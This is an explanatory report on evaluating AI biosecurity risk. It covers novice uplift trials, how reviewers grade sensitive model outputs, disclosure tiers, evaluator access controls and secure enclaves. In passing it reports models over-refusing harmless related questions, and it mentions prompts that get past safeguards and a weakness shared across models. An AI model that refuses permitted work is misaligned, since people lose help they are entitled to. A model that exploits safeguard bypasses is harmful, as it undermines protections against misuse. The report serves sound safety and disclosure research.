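The novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as the others, not 4.16 times, because 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A novice who is right 5% of the time has odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to being right 18% of the time.

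The two measures are fairly close when success is rare, but they differ more as the baseline success rate rises. The table shows this for a fixed odds ratio.

| Correct without models | Correct with models | Times as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.2 |

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase. The error is small here because the novices' baseline accuracy was so low, but it would be serious if somebody applied the multiplier to a task most people can already do.

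The gains were large on some individual sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. On one of the coding tasks, the scores were 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets where they had expert scores. This result is less impressive because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on sets such as the virology test.

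The results on written questions also come from only ten people, and usually only one person in each condition answered a given question. Some participants had tested language models or written prompts before, so they may have been better than most novices at getting answers. Test questions about laboratory problems measure whether someone can find the right answer, which is only part of solving the problem. Still, these limitations are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. On written biology questions, the models of 2025 clearly gave beginners help that they were not getting from the web.

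It is less clear how the models helped participants. Participants most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful help, followed by finding information, and only 12% named detecting errors. But when Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label participants' writing, major error corrections were 37 percentage points more common in the group with models. This estimate is very rough, with an interval from about 6 to 67 points. The researchers therefore suspect that correcting errors explains more of the improvement than explaining concepts does. That fits the clock example, in which rejecting one piece of bad advice could determine whether a repair succeeded.

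### When everyone had the key paper

Models made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, the long virology task. Participants without models scored 0.582 and those with models scored 0.534, a gap that is not statistically significant.

This was the task for which the researchers gave everyone the published paper it was based on. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the result, because people only had to read the right source instead of searching for it. If they are right, much of a model's benefit comes from finding the right source and recognising it, so a model helps less once a person has that source.

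Two details support this reading. The participants came from the same technically trained group that did the coding tasks, where models helped a great deal on two out of three, so the kind of participant probably doesn't explain the missing advantage. Models were also good at the part of the work that the researchers had removed. When the researchers ran models on the task alone, with web access but without the paper, the models consistently found and cited the appropriate literature.

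The task had several flaws, though. The researchers accidentally left a required instruction out of the participants' version, which affected three of the ten marking criteria for the last part. Both groups had the same faulty instructions, and the researchers marked them on the other seven criteria, so the error mainly spoils the comparison between people and models working alone. Refusals are a bigger problem. Two of the four models run alone refused most or all of the prompts. If participants met similar refusals, their models may have failed to help because of safeguards.

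The sample was also small, with about 15 people across both groups. The advantage disappeared unevenly across the six parts. The group with models did better on the fourth, while the other group did better on the second, third and fifth.

A proper test would need four groups: people with both the paper and a model, only the paper, only a model, and neither. Everyone in this trial had the paper, so the trial could not measure how much it raised the scores. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing one task with others that differ from it in many ways.

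A model's summary of a well-known paper may be little help to someone who already has the paper. The line in which the model picks out that paper from hundreds on the subject could be much more useful, and if so, it deserves more protection than the summary.

The result may not hold when the sources contain mistakes. If models help beginners mainly by correcting errors, they should also have helped people who struggled with a difficult paper. Either this paper was clear enough that few people made errors, or the evidence on error correction is weaker than it looks.

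### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, models were beating experts on biology tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an account of what happened next by one of the researchers involved.

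Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants came to a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

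Participants had five tasks, which together modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve, but participants had to work out a method and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

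The main measure was whether a participant finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models gave no advantage on this measure.

Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, but the work was far harder than they expected. With success so rare, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

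The researchers therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true effect is within that range, which runs from a moderate handicap to a large benefit, and about an 85% probability that AI helps at all. Unlike the figure of 4.16, this multiplier is a ratio of success rates, so it does mean 1.42 times as likely to succeed.

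The clearest sign of help was in growing human cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people start and get further, though few reached the end.

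Several things may have limited how much the models helped. On the DNA assembly task, they often recommended the wrong sequences or materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. More use of models did not predict more success with the cells, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture to ask what was wrong.

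*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* takes the two 2026 papers together as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is probably right for the models of 2025, though the trials also differed in their tasks, participants and measures of success. The laboratory result is a reason for caution about the last premise of the aggregation argument, that lack of information is the obstacle. Most people in both groups failed, and better written advice would have helped with only some of their problems.

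The trial also left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, or join the tasks into one continuous project. But they could use the models only during sessions, and a determined person might practise for longer or get better at prompting them. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

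Even a reliable measure of uplift would not measure marginal risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which models made people five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only their opinion, but they evidently expected other obstacles to keep much of the gain in success from increasing the risk.

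### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, covers two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario.

*Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the card, reports that participants who used Mythos Preview in the protocol trial averaged 4.3 critical failures, while those who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. A personal wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, adds that people with only the internet averaged 11.6 critical failures in the protocol trial.

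These figures are second-hand, and the two summaries differ slightly on the score for Opus 4.6. If they are roughly right, marginal risk depends a lot on the point of comparison. There were about seven fewer critical failures with the new model than with the internet, but only about two fewer than with the older model.

The same issue affects all trials with an internet-only group, because researchers bar that group from using AI tools that a wrongdoer could use today. These trials therefore tend to overstate the marginal risk of a leaked transcript, unless it comes from a model that is much more capable or much less guarded than the public ones.

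The modest laboratory result from 2025 may no longer hold. In June 2026, Anthropic said it thought a later model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers with access to it without safeguards. That is a company's overall judgement, and it concerns a different kind of user from the novices in the trials. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, encouraged the company to expand its human-run evaluations. GovAI's essay calls for new randomised trials, ideally every six months, to check what the benchmarks seem to show.

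### From an average person to a particular transcript

In the trials, beginners answered difficult questions much better with models than with the web, which gives evaluators some reason to treat written outputs as more helpful than the public facts they contain. The trials give less reason to think that the same outputs would get a beginner through the physical work. Text that helps someone plan, choose sources or solve a problem on a computer is therefore more likely to be sensitive than text about a technique that people learn mainly with their hands.

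But an average effect on people is a poor guide to what an evaluator should do with a particular file. Suppose 100 beginners each ask a model about a broken grandfather clock. Without help, each has a 5% chance of repairing it. Ninety-five of the conversations make no difference, but the other five contain advice that gives a beginner who follows it a 65% chance. The average chance of success is then 8%.

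If a trial compared these beginners with 100 others who had no model, the expected result would be about eight repairs with the model and five without. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the researchers would probably report no significant effect. Yet they would have five transcripts on file that make a reader 13 times as likely to succeed.

A trial can also show a large average effect even if the individual transcripts would be of little use to anyone else. A model might help nearly everyone repair their clocks by looking at photographs and answering questions as they work. Each transcript would be about one person's clock, so someone whose clock had a different fault might learn almost nothing from it. Trials measure the effect of access to a model that responds to its user, whereas someone reading a stolen transcript can't ask follow-up questions.

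The trials may also understate how much the best saved outputs could help people, because novices are not very good at using models. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the best model working alone scored 0.492 on a set of molecular biology questions, while novices with models scored 0.253. An evaluator's saved copy of that model's answers would therefore be nearly twice as accurate as the answers novices produced with models.

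*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from a model than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Readers of a transcript can't ask questions, so their training would help only by letting them spot a wrong step that a novice would follow.

The direct way to find out whether a transcript is dangerous would be to compare a group of new readers who are given it with a group who search the web instead. None of the three trials did this. Testing thousands of files this way would be slow and expensive, and the evaluators would have to show the most worrying ones to more people. In practice, somebody has to read the output and estimate what it would add for a particular kind of reader.

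## How do evaluators decide how sensitive an output is?

Evaluators have no agreed scale for grading a single transcript. Most published scales grade related material, such as the kinds of information in a study report, the questions people ask a model, or the plans they write with its help. Together, these scales suggest five questions a reviewer can ask about an output.

### Five questions about one output

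A reviewer needs to know how severe the harm would be if somebody used the output successfully. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, using only scenarios meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Setting a minimum like this stops reviewers from restricting every answer that sounds unpleasant.

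The reviewer also has to judge how much the output adds to what is already public. Gupta and colleagues compare a model's help with what people can get from search engines, published literature and online forums. RAND's researchers made a similar comparison when they separated "harmful" outputs from "unfortunate" ones.

Evaluators consider how complete and correct the output is. In the trial, experts scored each stage of a plan for accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated the chance that the stage would succeed. They also estimated the chance that the whole plan would work, which can be much lower than the chance for any single stage because the chances multiply, as in the clock example. The experts did not know which plans people had written with a model, so this could not bias their scores.

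Who could use an output depends on how much it leaves unexplained. For biology, Gupta and colleagues defined a non-expert as someone who had passed at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. An answer this person could follow might be useless to someone who has never studied biology, so the reviewer should record what kind of reader they assumed when grading.

Finally, evaluators ask whether other people could get the same answer from a released model. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 398 risky prompts to 52 models in *BioTIER*, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The most permissive model, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of them. The researchers did not check whether the answers were any good, so 379 is an upper limit on the number of useful ones.

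Safeguards also change. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the risky prompts in May 2026 and 73.5% by July. Over the same period, the refusal rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. A note that "a public model will also answer this" therefore needs a date, unless people have already downloaded the model.

A secret that others will soon discover is worth less than one that would last. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, work through an invented case. A weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and it will become widely known in ten years anyway. Publishing it now would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20. If risk grows in proportion to time, the risk from this design rises by half, which adds 2.5% to the total. (Bakerlee and Alexanian write "percentage points",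 but a total risk of 4% would rise only to 4.1%.)

An unreleased model's answers may stay exclusive for much less time than the secret in the example. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts open-weight models about four months behind closed ones in capability. If the secret would last four months instead of ten years, publishing it now would add only about 0.06% to the total risk. This estimate may be too low for a real transcript, because an answer that a model would give if asked is less exposed than a published one, since somebody still has to think of the question.

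A reviewer shouldn't simply add up the five answers. An output on a catastrophic subject may need no protection if it adds nothing to what textbooks already say, while a small addition could matter a great deal if it removes the one obstacle that stops most people.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published reporting tiers that sort the contents of a biological safety study by who should receive them. An asterisk marks a category whose tier may change depending on the study's results.

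| Tier | Who receives it | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' background; limitations; models tested\*; sample tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\* |
| 2 | Trusted networks | In-depth methods; full threat models\*; detailed analysis of results\*; model enhancements\* |
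| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the model's risks | Training data; private datasets; specific model vulnerabilities\* |

Trusted networks include government agencies, known researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. Even from these networks, the Forum would keep mostly private the most severe threat models, which describe who might cause harm and by what steps. Enhancements are techniques that improve a model's performance, such as scaffolding. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted to publish them, but not enough agreed for the Forum to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that evaluators could publish how many hours they spent on enhancements.

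The top tier is open by default, but the Forum asks evaluators to censor parts of it. For example, a report on a private benchmark should include one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. Restrictions on the bottom tier can be temporary. Evaluators may share a vulnerability more widely after the developer fixes it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

The asterisks matter because the contents of a category can vary widely. "Main findings" could mean that the model failed every test, or that it helped somebody discover a new threat. The sensitivity of some categories without an asterisk also depends on the results. In footnotes, the Forum allows evaluators to withhold the exact branch of biology or to describe the participants only in general terms.

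The tiers have no category for the model's answers, so an evaluator has to classify a transcript by analogy. They might treat it like a private dataset if it contains as much correct advice as an answer key, or like a vulnerability if it shows how to get past a safeguard.

### Should evaluators say more when a model fails?

Some experts told the Forum that evaluators should disclose more when they claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. If the model lacks the ability, there is less to hide. Outsiders also have more reason to check the claim, because a developer may rely on it to release the model with fewer protections. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

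The argument is stronger for methods and scores than for test materials. An expert's answer key is just as useful to a wrongdoer when the model fails the test. The model may also have failed because of poor prompting, and publishing the questions would then give others a list of things to try with better prompts or a newer model. But a claim that a model can't do something is close to worthless without detail about the prompting, because nobody outside the company can tell whether the evaluators tried hard enough.

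Gupta and colleagues took an intermediate approach. They reported that their trial confirmed a material improvement only in radiological planning, and they named the three other fields where it did not. They also stressed that the results came from a controlled test before release and did not describe the deployed model.

### Two scales for grading questions

BioTIER sorts prompts by who should get an answer. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt needed unanimous approval after three rounds of review.

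| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, apart from vetted researchers testing the safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

The last set includes harmless questions on subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as the history of biological weapons treaties. The strictest models make most of their mistakes on these questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the risky prompts, more than any other model, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Models do not always follow the experts' ranking. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model refused 62.9% of the prompts that nobody should get answers to, but 67.3% of the prompts that verified researchers should get answers to.

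An evaluator could use the three sets for a quick first sort of transcripts, but it would be rough because a model can give a useless answer to a dangerous question or sensitive details in response to a harmless one. Marshall and colleagues count any substantive reply as an answer, even an incomplete one, and acknowledge that expert classification involves subjective judgement about the thresholds.

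In an older project, *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had to decide which questions were safe to publish. They wanted a public test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber security that would not itself teach anyone to do harm, so they wrote questions about knowledge that comes before the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. This is what "proxy" means in the benchmark's full name, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.

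Experts then flagged any questions that seemed sensitive in their own view of the risks, and Li and colleagues removed those immediately. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped assess whether publication complied with US export controls.

The filtering removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test. Two models scored about as well on these as on the published questions, both before and after the researchers tried to erase hazardous knowledge from the models. This is decent evidence that the published questions were a reasonable substitute for the private ones. It also shows that sensitivity differs from difficulty, since the withheld questions were no harder for the models of the time.

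### Grading the sourdough study

If reviving a rye starter were dangerous and a company had to grade the records of the invented sourdough study, the Forum's tiers would give roughly these grades, with asterisks as before.

| Item | Tier | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The question "Can the model give expert advice on sourdough?" | 1 | Little, as it names no method |
| The model's name | 1\* | The model is easy to misuse |
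| One sample question, without the type of flour or the smell | 1\* | The remaining details still give too much away |
| The average score of 61%, against 55% for professional bakers | 1\* | Beating professionals counts as crossing a threshold |
| Separate scores for starters, shaping and baking | 2\* | They show where the model is most useful |
| The head-baker prompt | 2\* | Reviewers think outsiders need it to check the result |
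| All 48 questions and their answer keys | 3 | Another trusted evaluator needs them |
| A prompt that gets past the released model's safeguards | 3\* | The developer fixes the weakness |
| The model's answer about the failing starter | Unclear | See below |
| The baker's note, "Twelve hours, not 48" | Unclear | Whether it stays with the answer |

The model's answer was right about the heat but wrong about the feeding interval. Two careful reviewers, Ana and Ben, could disagree about it.

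Ana wants to keep the answer private because it picks the right cause out of perhaps a dozen, and she thinks a beginner would see the starter collapse well before 48 hours and feed it sooner. Ben would share it with trusted networks. He points out that every baking book mentions heat, and he expects that a beginner who trusts the model would starve the starter again. They agree about the severity and what the text says, but disagree about how an imagined beginner would behave.

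The two evaluators can at least check whether a released model gives the same advice. Typing the question into another company's chatbot would disclose it to that company, so they run an open-weight model on their own computer. If its answer is as good, there is little reason to keep the original answer private. If it isn't, they still have to make a judgement about beginners that neither can prove. Either way, they should grade the baker's note with the original answer, because the note corrects that answer's only mistake.

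The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers can matter as much as their skill. Suppose three reviewers each flag a harmless item 10% of the time and miss a dangerous one 20% of the time. If a single flag is enough to restrict an item, as in the first stage of Li and colleagues' filtering, the group restricts 27% of harmless items and misses less than 1% of dangerous ones. If a majority must flag an item, the group restricts about 3% of harmless items but misses about 10% of dangerous ones. These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. Reviewers with the same training will probably make many of the same mistakes, so adding reviewers helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

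### Experts, wrong answers and attention

Only somebody who knows the right answer can reliably judge whether an output is correct. Evaluators therefore have to show their most worrying material to the people best able to use it. Experts may also be poor judges of what a beginner would find difficult, since they learned the basics long ago.

Written criteria help evaluators decide how sensitive an output is, but they don't settle the hard cases. In *BioDisclose* (2026), human graders agreed closely when they used a four-level scale for biomedical answers, but the most consequential errors came at the boundary between two adjacent levels. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) finds that experts rating AI responses disagreed more about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, than about any other type of risk. Reviewers of dangerous biology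 may be no more consistent about their worst cases, although the two subjects are so different that the comparison is weak evidence.

Accuracy scores can also understate how sensitive an output is, because a wrong answer can contain a useful hint. A model might name a promising approach and then get every step wrong. An expert would give the instructions a low mark, but a capable reader could ignore them and look up the approach. Bakerlee and Alexanian give a historical example of how drawing attention to an idea can matter. In a 1999 email, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern that such weapons were simple to produce. Reviewers should therefore grade the idea separately from the instructions.

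Bakerlee and Alexanian think it is generally safe to discuss what is already well known, and they worry more about drawing attention to obscure public facts. Their guidance sometimes depends on the level of detail. They would let people say that some companies that make DNA to order don't screen their customers adequately, but not circulate a list of those companies. They also warn that objecting to a remark can draw attention to it, so it is sometimes better to change the subject.

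### When silence gives the result away

Evaluators who publish details only after reassuring results have a similar problem, because readers can learn something from missing details. Suppose one in ten of a company's studies finds a serious danger. The company withholds the details of all of these, and of 5% of the others for commercial reasons. Out of 1,000 studies, it withholds details from 100 dangerous ones and 45 harmless ones. A reader who notices that a study's details are missing can therefore put the chance of danger at 69%, up from 10%. If the company also withheld the details of half of the harmless studies, the figure would be only 18%, but the public would lose a lot of harmless information.

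The Forum's advice limits the damage, since a company that publishes the overall level of risk has already disclosed that there is a danger. But leaving out finer details can still reveal where the danger is. If the bread company always reports separate scores for starters, shaping and baking, and one year leaves out starters, its competitors and enemies will know where to look. American courts have protected a similar gap in an alphabetical list of countries for the same reason.

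Marshall and colleagues faced this problem when they found that dangerous prompts on one theme got past nearly every model. The four strictest models made between 42% and 45% of their wrong disclosures on that theme, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. For safety, the researchers replaced the theme's name with a code. This hides the subject, but readers still learn that almost all models share a weakness, and some may go looking for it. Leaving out the finding would have avoided this risk, but it would also have put less public pressure on developers to fix the weakness.

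The simplest remedy is to decide what to publish before seeing the results, and to publish the same items whatever the results are. For example, a company could always report an overall score and never report scores by topic. This conflicts with the case for saying more when a model fails. If a company gives full details when a model fails but only a risk level when it succeeds, readers can tell which happened from the length of the report. To keep most of both benefits, the company could give outside reviewers the extra details about a failed model in confidence and keep the public report the same length in every case.

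## Who may see the outputs during a study?

Nobody can grade an output without reading it, so evaluators have to limit access before they know how sensitive the material is. They usually do this by role, because the developer, the outside evaluator, the graders, the participants, the funders and any government partner need different parts of the record.

The usual rule is that people get access only to what their own job requires. Security specialists call this least privilege, and in government it is called "need to know." In the invented sourdough study, it might work like this.

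| Person | Needs to see | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who runs the test | Enough answers to spot technical failures | Answer keys |
| Baker who grades | A batch of answers with their keys | The head-baker prompt and other batches |
| Beginner taking part in a trial | The questions and the answers they receive | Answer keys and other people's answers |
| Developer of the model | Answers that reveal a fault in the model or its safeguards | The remaining questions and keys |
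| Funder | Scores, methods and costs | The answers |
| Government partner | The few answers that suggest a serious danger | Most of the rest |

In practice, the engineer on a small team may also be a grader and may have written half of the questions. The developer's computers also usually produce the answers, so the developer could read all of them regardless of the permissions in the table.

### The developer and the outside evaluator

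An outside evaluator normally tests a closed model by sending questions over the internet to the developer's computers. The developer receives those questions as plain text. It can promise not to log them, but the evaluator has no easy way to check.

Developers also worry about what evaluators might do or learn with their access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who tests the safety filters will learn how to get past them. Some evaluators also see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and a skilled person can use these to work out parts of the model's design. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

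Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator can only ask questions and read the answers, though the model may have its safeguards off. Grey-box access also gives the evaluator a limited view of the model's internal workings and lets them train it on chosen data. White-box access gives full access to the internal workings. More access makes the results more reliable, but it also increases the amount of sensitive information the evaluator could leak.

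Some of the controls they propose are legal, such as non-disclosure agreements and written rules of engagement. Others are technical, including encrypted file transfer, temporary accounts that close automatically, a ban on wireless connections for outside devices, and a log of who opened which file. For the most sensitive documents, they suggest on-site reading rooms, escorts and personnel screening. Most of these controls come from security standards and practice in other industries, so they are better evidence of what AI companies could do than of what those companies do now.

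These measures guard against different kinds of leak. A non-disclosure agreement may deter someone who fears for their career, but it can't recover a leaked file. A log can show who opened a transcript, usually after the damage is done, but not whether they photographed the screen. A supervised reading room makes copying much harder, but it is slow and expensive, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack staff with the time or experience to run such arrangements.

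Sometimes a short statement can replace the outputs. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. METR did not need OpenAI's transcripts to get this confirmation, but it had to trust that the company's statement was accurate.

Evaluators can keep everything on a computer with no network connection only if they have a copy of the model. They can easily get a copy of an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model will almost never give them one.

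### Graders

Graders may read more outputs than anyone else, and automatic grading can spare them most of that reading. In the sourdough study, a second model marked all 480 answers and a baker read only 48. But evaluators want a person to check the highest-scoring answers, which are often the most sensitive. A sensitive study needs the auto-grader to run on the evaluator's own computers, because otherwise another company will receive both the answers and the answer key.

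Some studies rely on human graders throughout. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1,010 open-ended prompts about the misuse of bacteria. They withheld the model's name because it rarely refused. Fifteen experts then rated 942 of the responses. Some had doctorates in microbiology or a related field, while others knew about biological weapons or the covert operations of terrorists and states. They worked through online tools on their own schedules.

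Each expert rated about 200 to 400 responses, so an average of three to six experts read each response. Among other things, they scored how hazardous the response would be if it became public.

Ackerman and colleagues supply no answer key with their prompts, which they note makes it less hazardous to name real pathogens in them. But without a key, an auto-grader has nothing to compare the model's answers with, so more people read those answers.

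Grading software that shows one prompt at a time could also limit how much a careless or dishonest grader could copy in one visit. Twelve of the experts used a tool that presented all the prompts at once, as a database, and three began with a prototype that showed them one at a time. The researchers built the prototype for convenience. It skipped some of the prompts, and all three experts eventually switched to the other tool.

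### The two-way secrecy problem

The developer wants to keep its model secret from the evaluator, who wants to keep the test questions secret from the developer. Questions and answer keys may be sensitive, particularly if a government wrote them using classified knowledge. They also lose their value if they end up in a model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

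The simplest solution is a contract in which the developer promises not to keep the questions. This may be enough to deter deliberate cheating, since a company that broke its promise would risk its reputation. It offers less protection against accidents, such as someone later adding an automatic backup to a training set.

The developer could instead give the evaluator a copy of the model. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outsider a readable copy of a frontier model in order to protect a benchmark. A third party could also hold both the model and the questions, but then both sides would have to trust it with their secrets.

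*TRUCE* (2024) proposed replacing the third party with a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The developer and the evaluator each encrypt their material so that only the enclave can unlock it. The test runs inside the enclave, and only the results come out.

### How an enclave keeps two secrets

Trask and colleagues explain the method in detail. Simplified, it has six steps.

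1. One side rents a computer with a special chip. The manufacturer has burned secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign messages that nobody else can forge.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. Someone who opened up the machine would find only scrambled data.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it agreed to use.
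4. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, as long as the enclave confirms that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever side they have chosen, and shuts down.

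The fingerprint prevents one side from showing the other a harmless program and then running a different one. But it is only a long number, so to know which program it identifies, somebody has to build the same software from public source code and get the same fingerprint.

With this method, both sides still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer has kept its keys safe and won't conspire with the company that owns the computer. They also need the software in the enclave to be free of serious flaws.

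### Two trials of enclaves

The first trial, in 2024, was a rehearsal with GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, so neither side risked revealing anything secret. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, ran it with Anthropic and the UK institute. The enclave was meant to hide the model from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, though Anthropic could see the code that fed in the questions. According to Trask and colleagues, the trial used five questions.

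Beers and Toner concluded that developers can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside researchers. That conclusion was premature, because their test used a public model and five public questions. They were more justified in noting that the developer could still veto any question it disliked, and that a law might be needed to override a veto.

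In the second trial, Trask and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on prompts that were actually secret. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. No model had ever processed them, and the companies that supplied them had worked under strict non-disclosure rules. Staff at AVERI, a research institute that audits AI systems, encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and graded the outputs. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own private prompts.

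The researchers acknowledge that the trial fell short of the full method in three ways. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model, or confirm that it used only approved functions, because some of the code was proprietary and rewriting it would have taken too much work. Outsiders could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services also signed and checked the report that contained the fingerprint.

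These gaps matter because Google, which was not supposed to see the questions, supplied the model, the hidden code, the cloud computers and the check on the enclave. AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted the arrangement. The trial is good evidence that an enclave can prevent accidental leaks, since nobody at Google received the prompts in the normal course of work. It is much weaker evidence that an enclave would protect an evaluator from a developer determined to cheat. Most of the people who wrote the paper work for Google or OpenMined, so an outside review would be useful.

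Model size is another obstacle. The trial ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes and would need at least 13 such chips working together inside the protected environment. Trask and colleagues still think that legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the computing does.

An enclave also does little to protect the most sensitive material, the model's outputs. In the second trial, the outputs left the enclave and AVERI's staff read them. An auto-grader inside the enclave could have released only the scores, but then nobody could have checked its grading or noticed a dangerous answer it had marked wrong.

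Hiding the outputs from the developer also has a drawback, because the developer needs to see at least some of a model's dangerous answers to fix the problem. Evaluators who use an enclave should probably agree beforehand on which answers they will hand over and who will choose them.

### The nuclear partnership

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, dealt with a similar problem without an enclave. A company can't easily judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons, because most people who know which answers are correct hold classified knowledge and can't explain their reasoning to staff who lack clearance.

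The NNSA began by red-teaming Anthropic's models itself. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that a pilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not publish the findings because they were sensitive, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. Neither could give the other its best evidence. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

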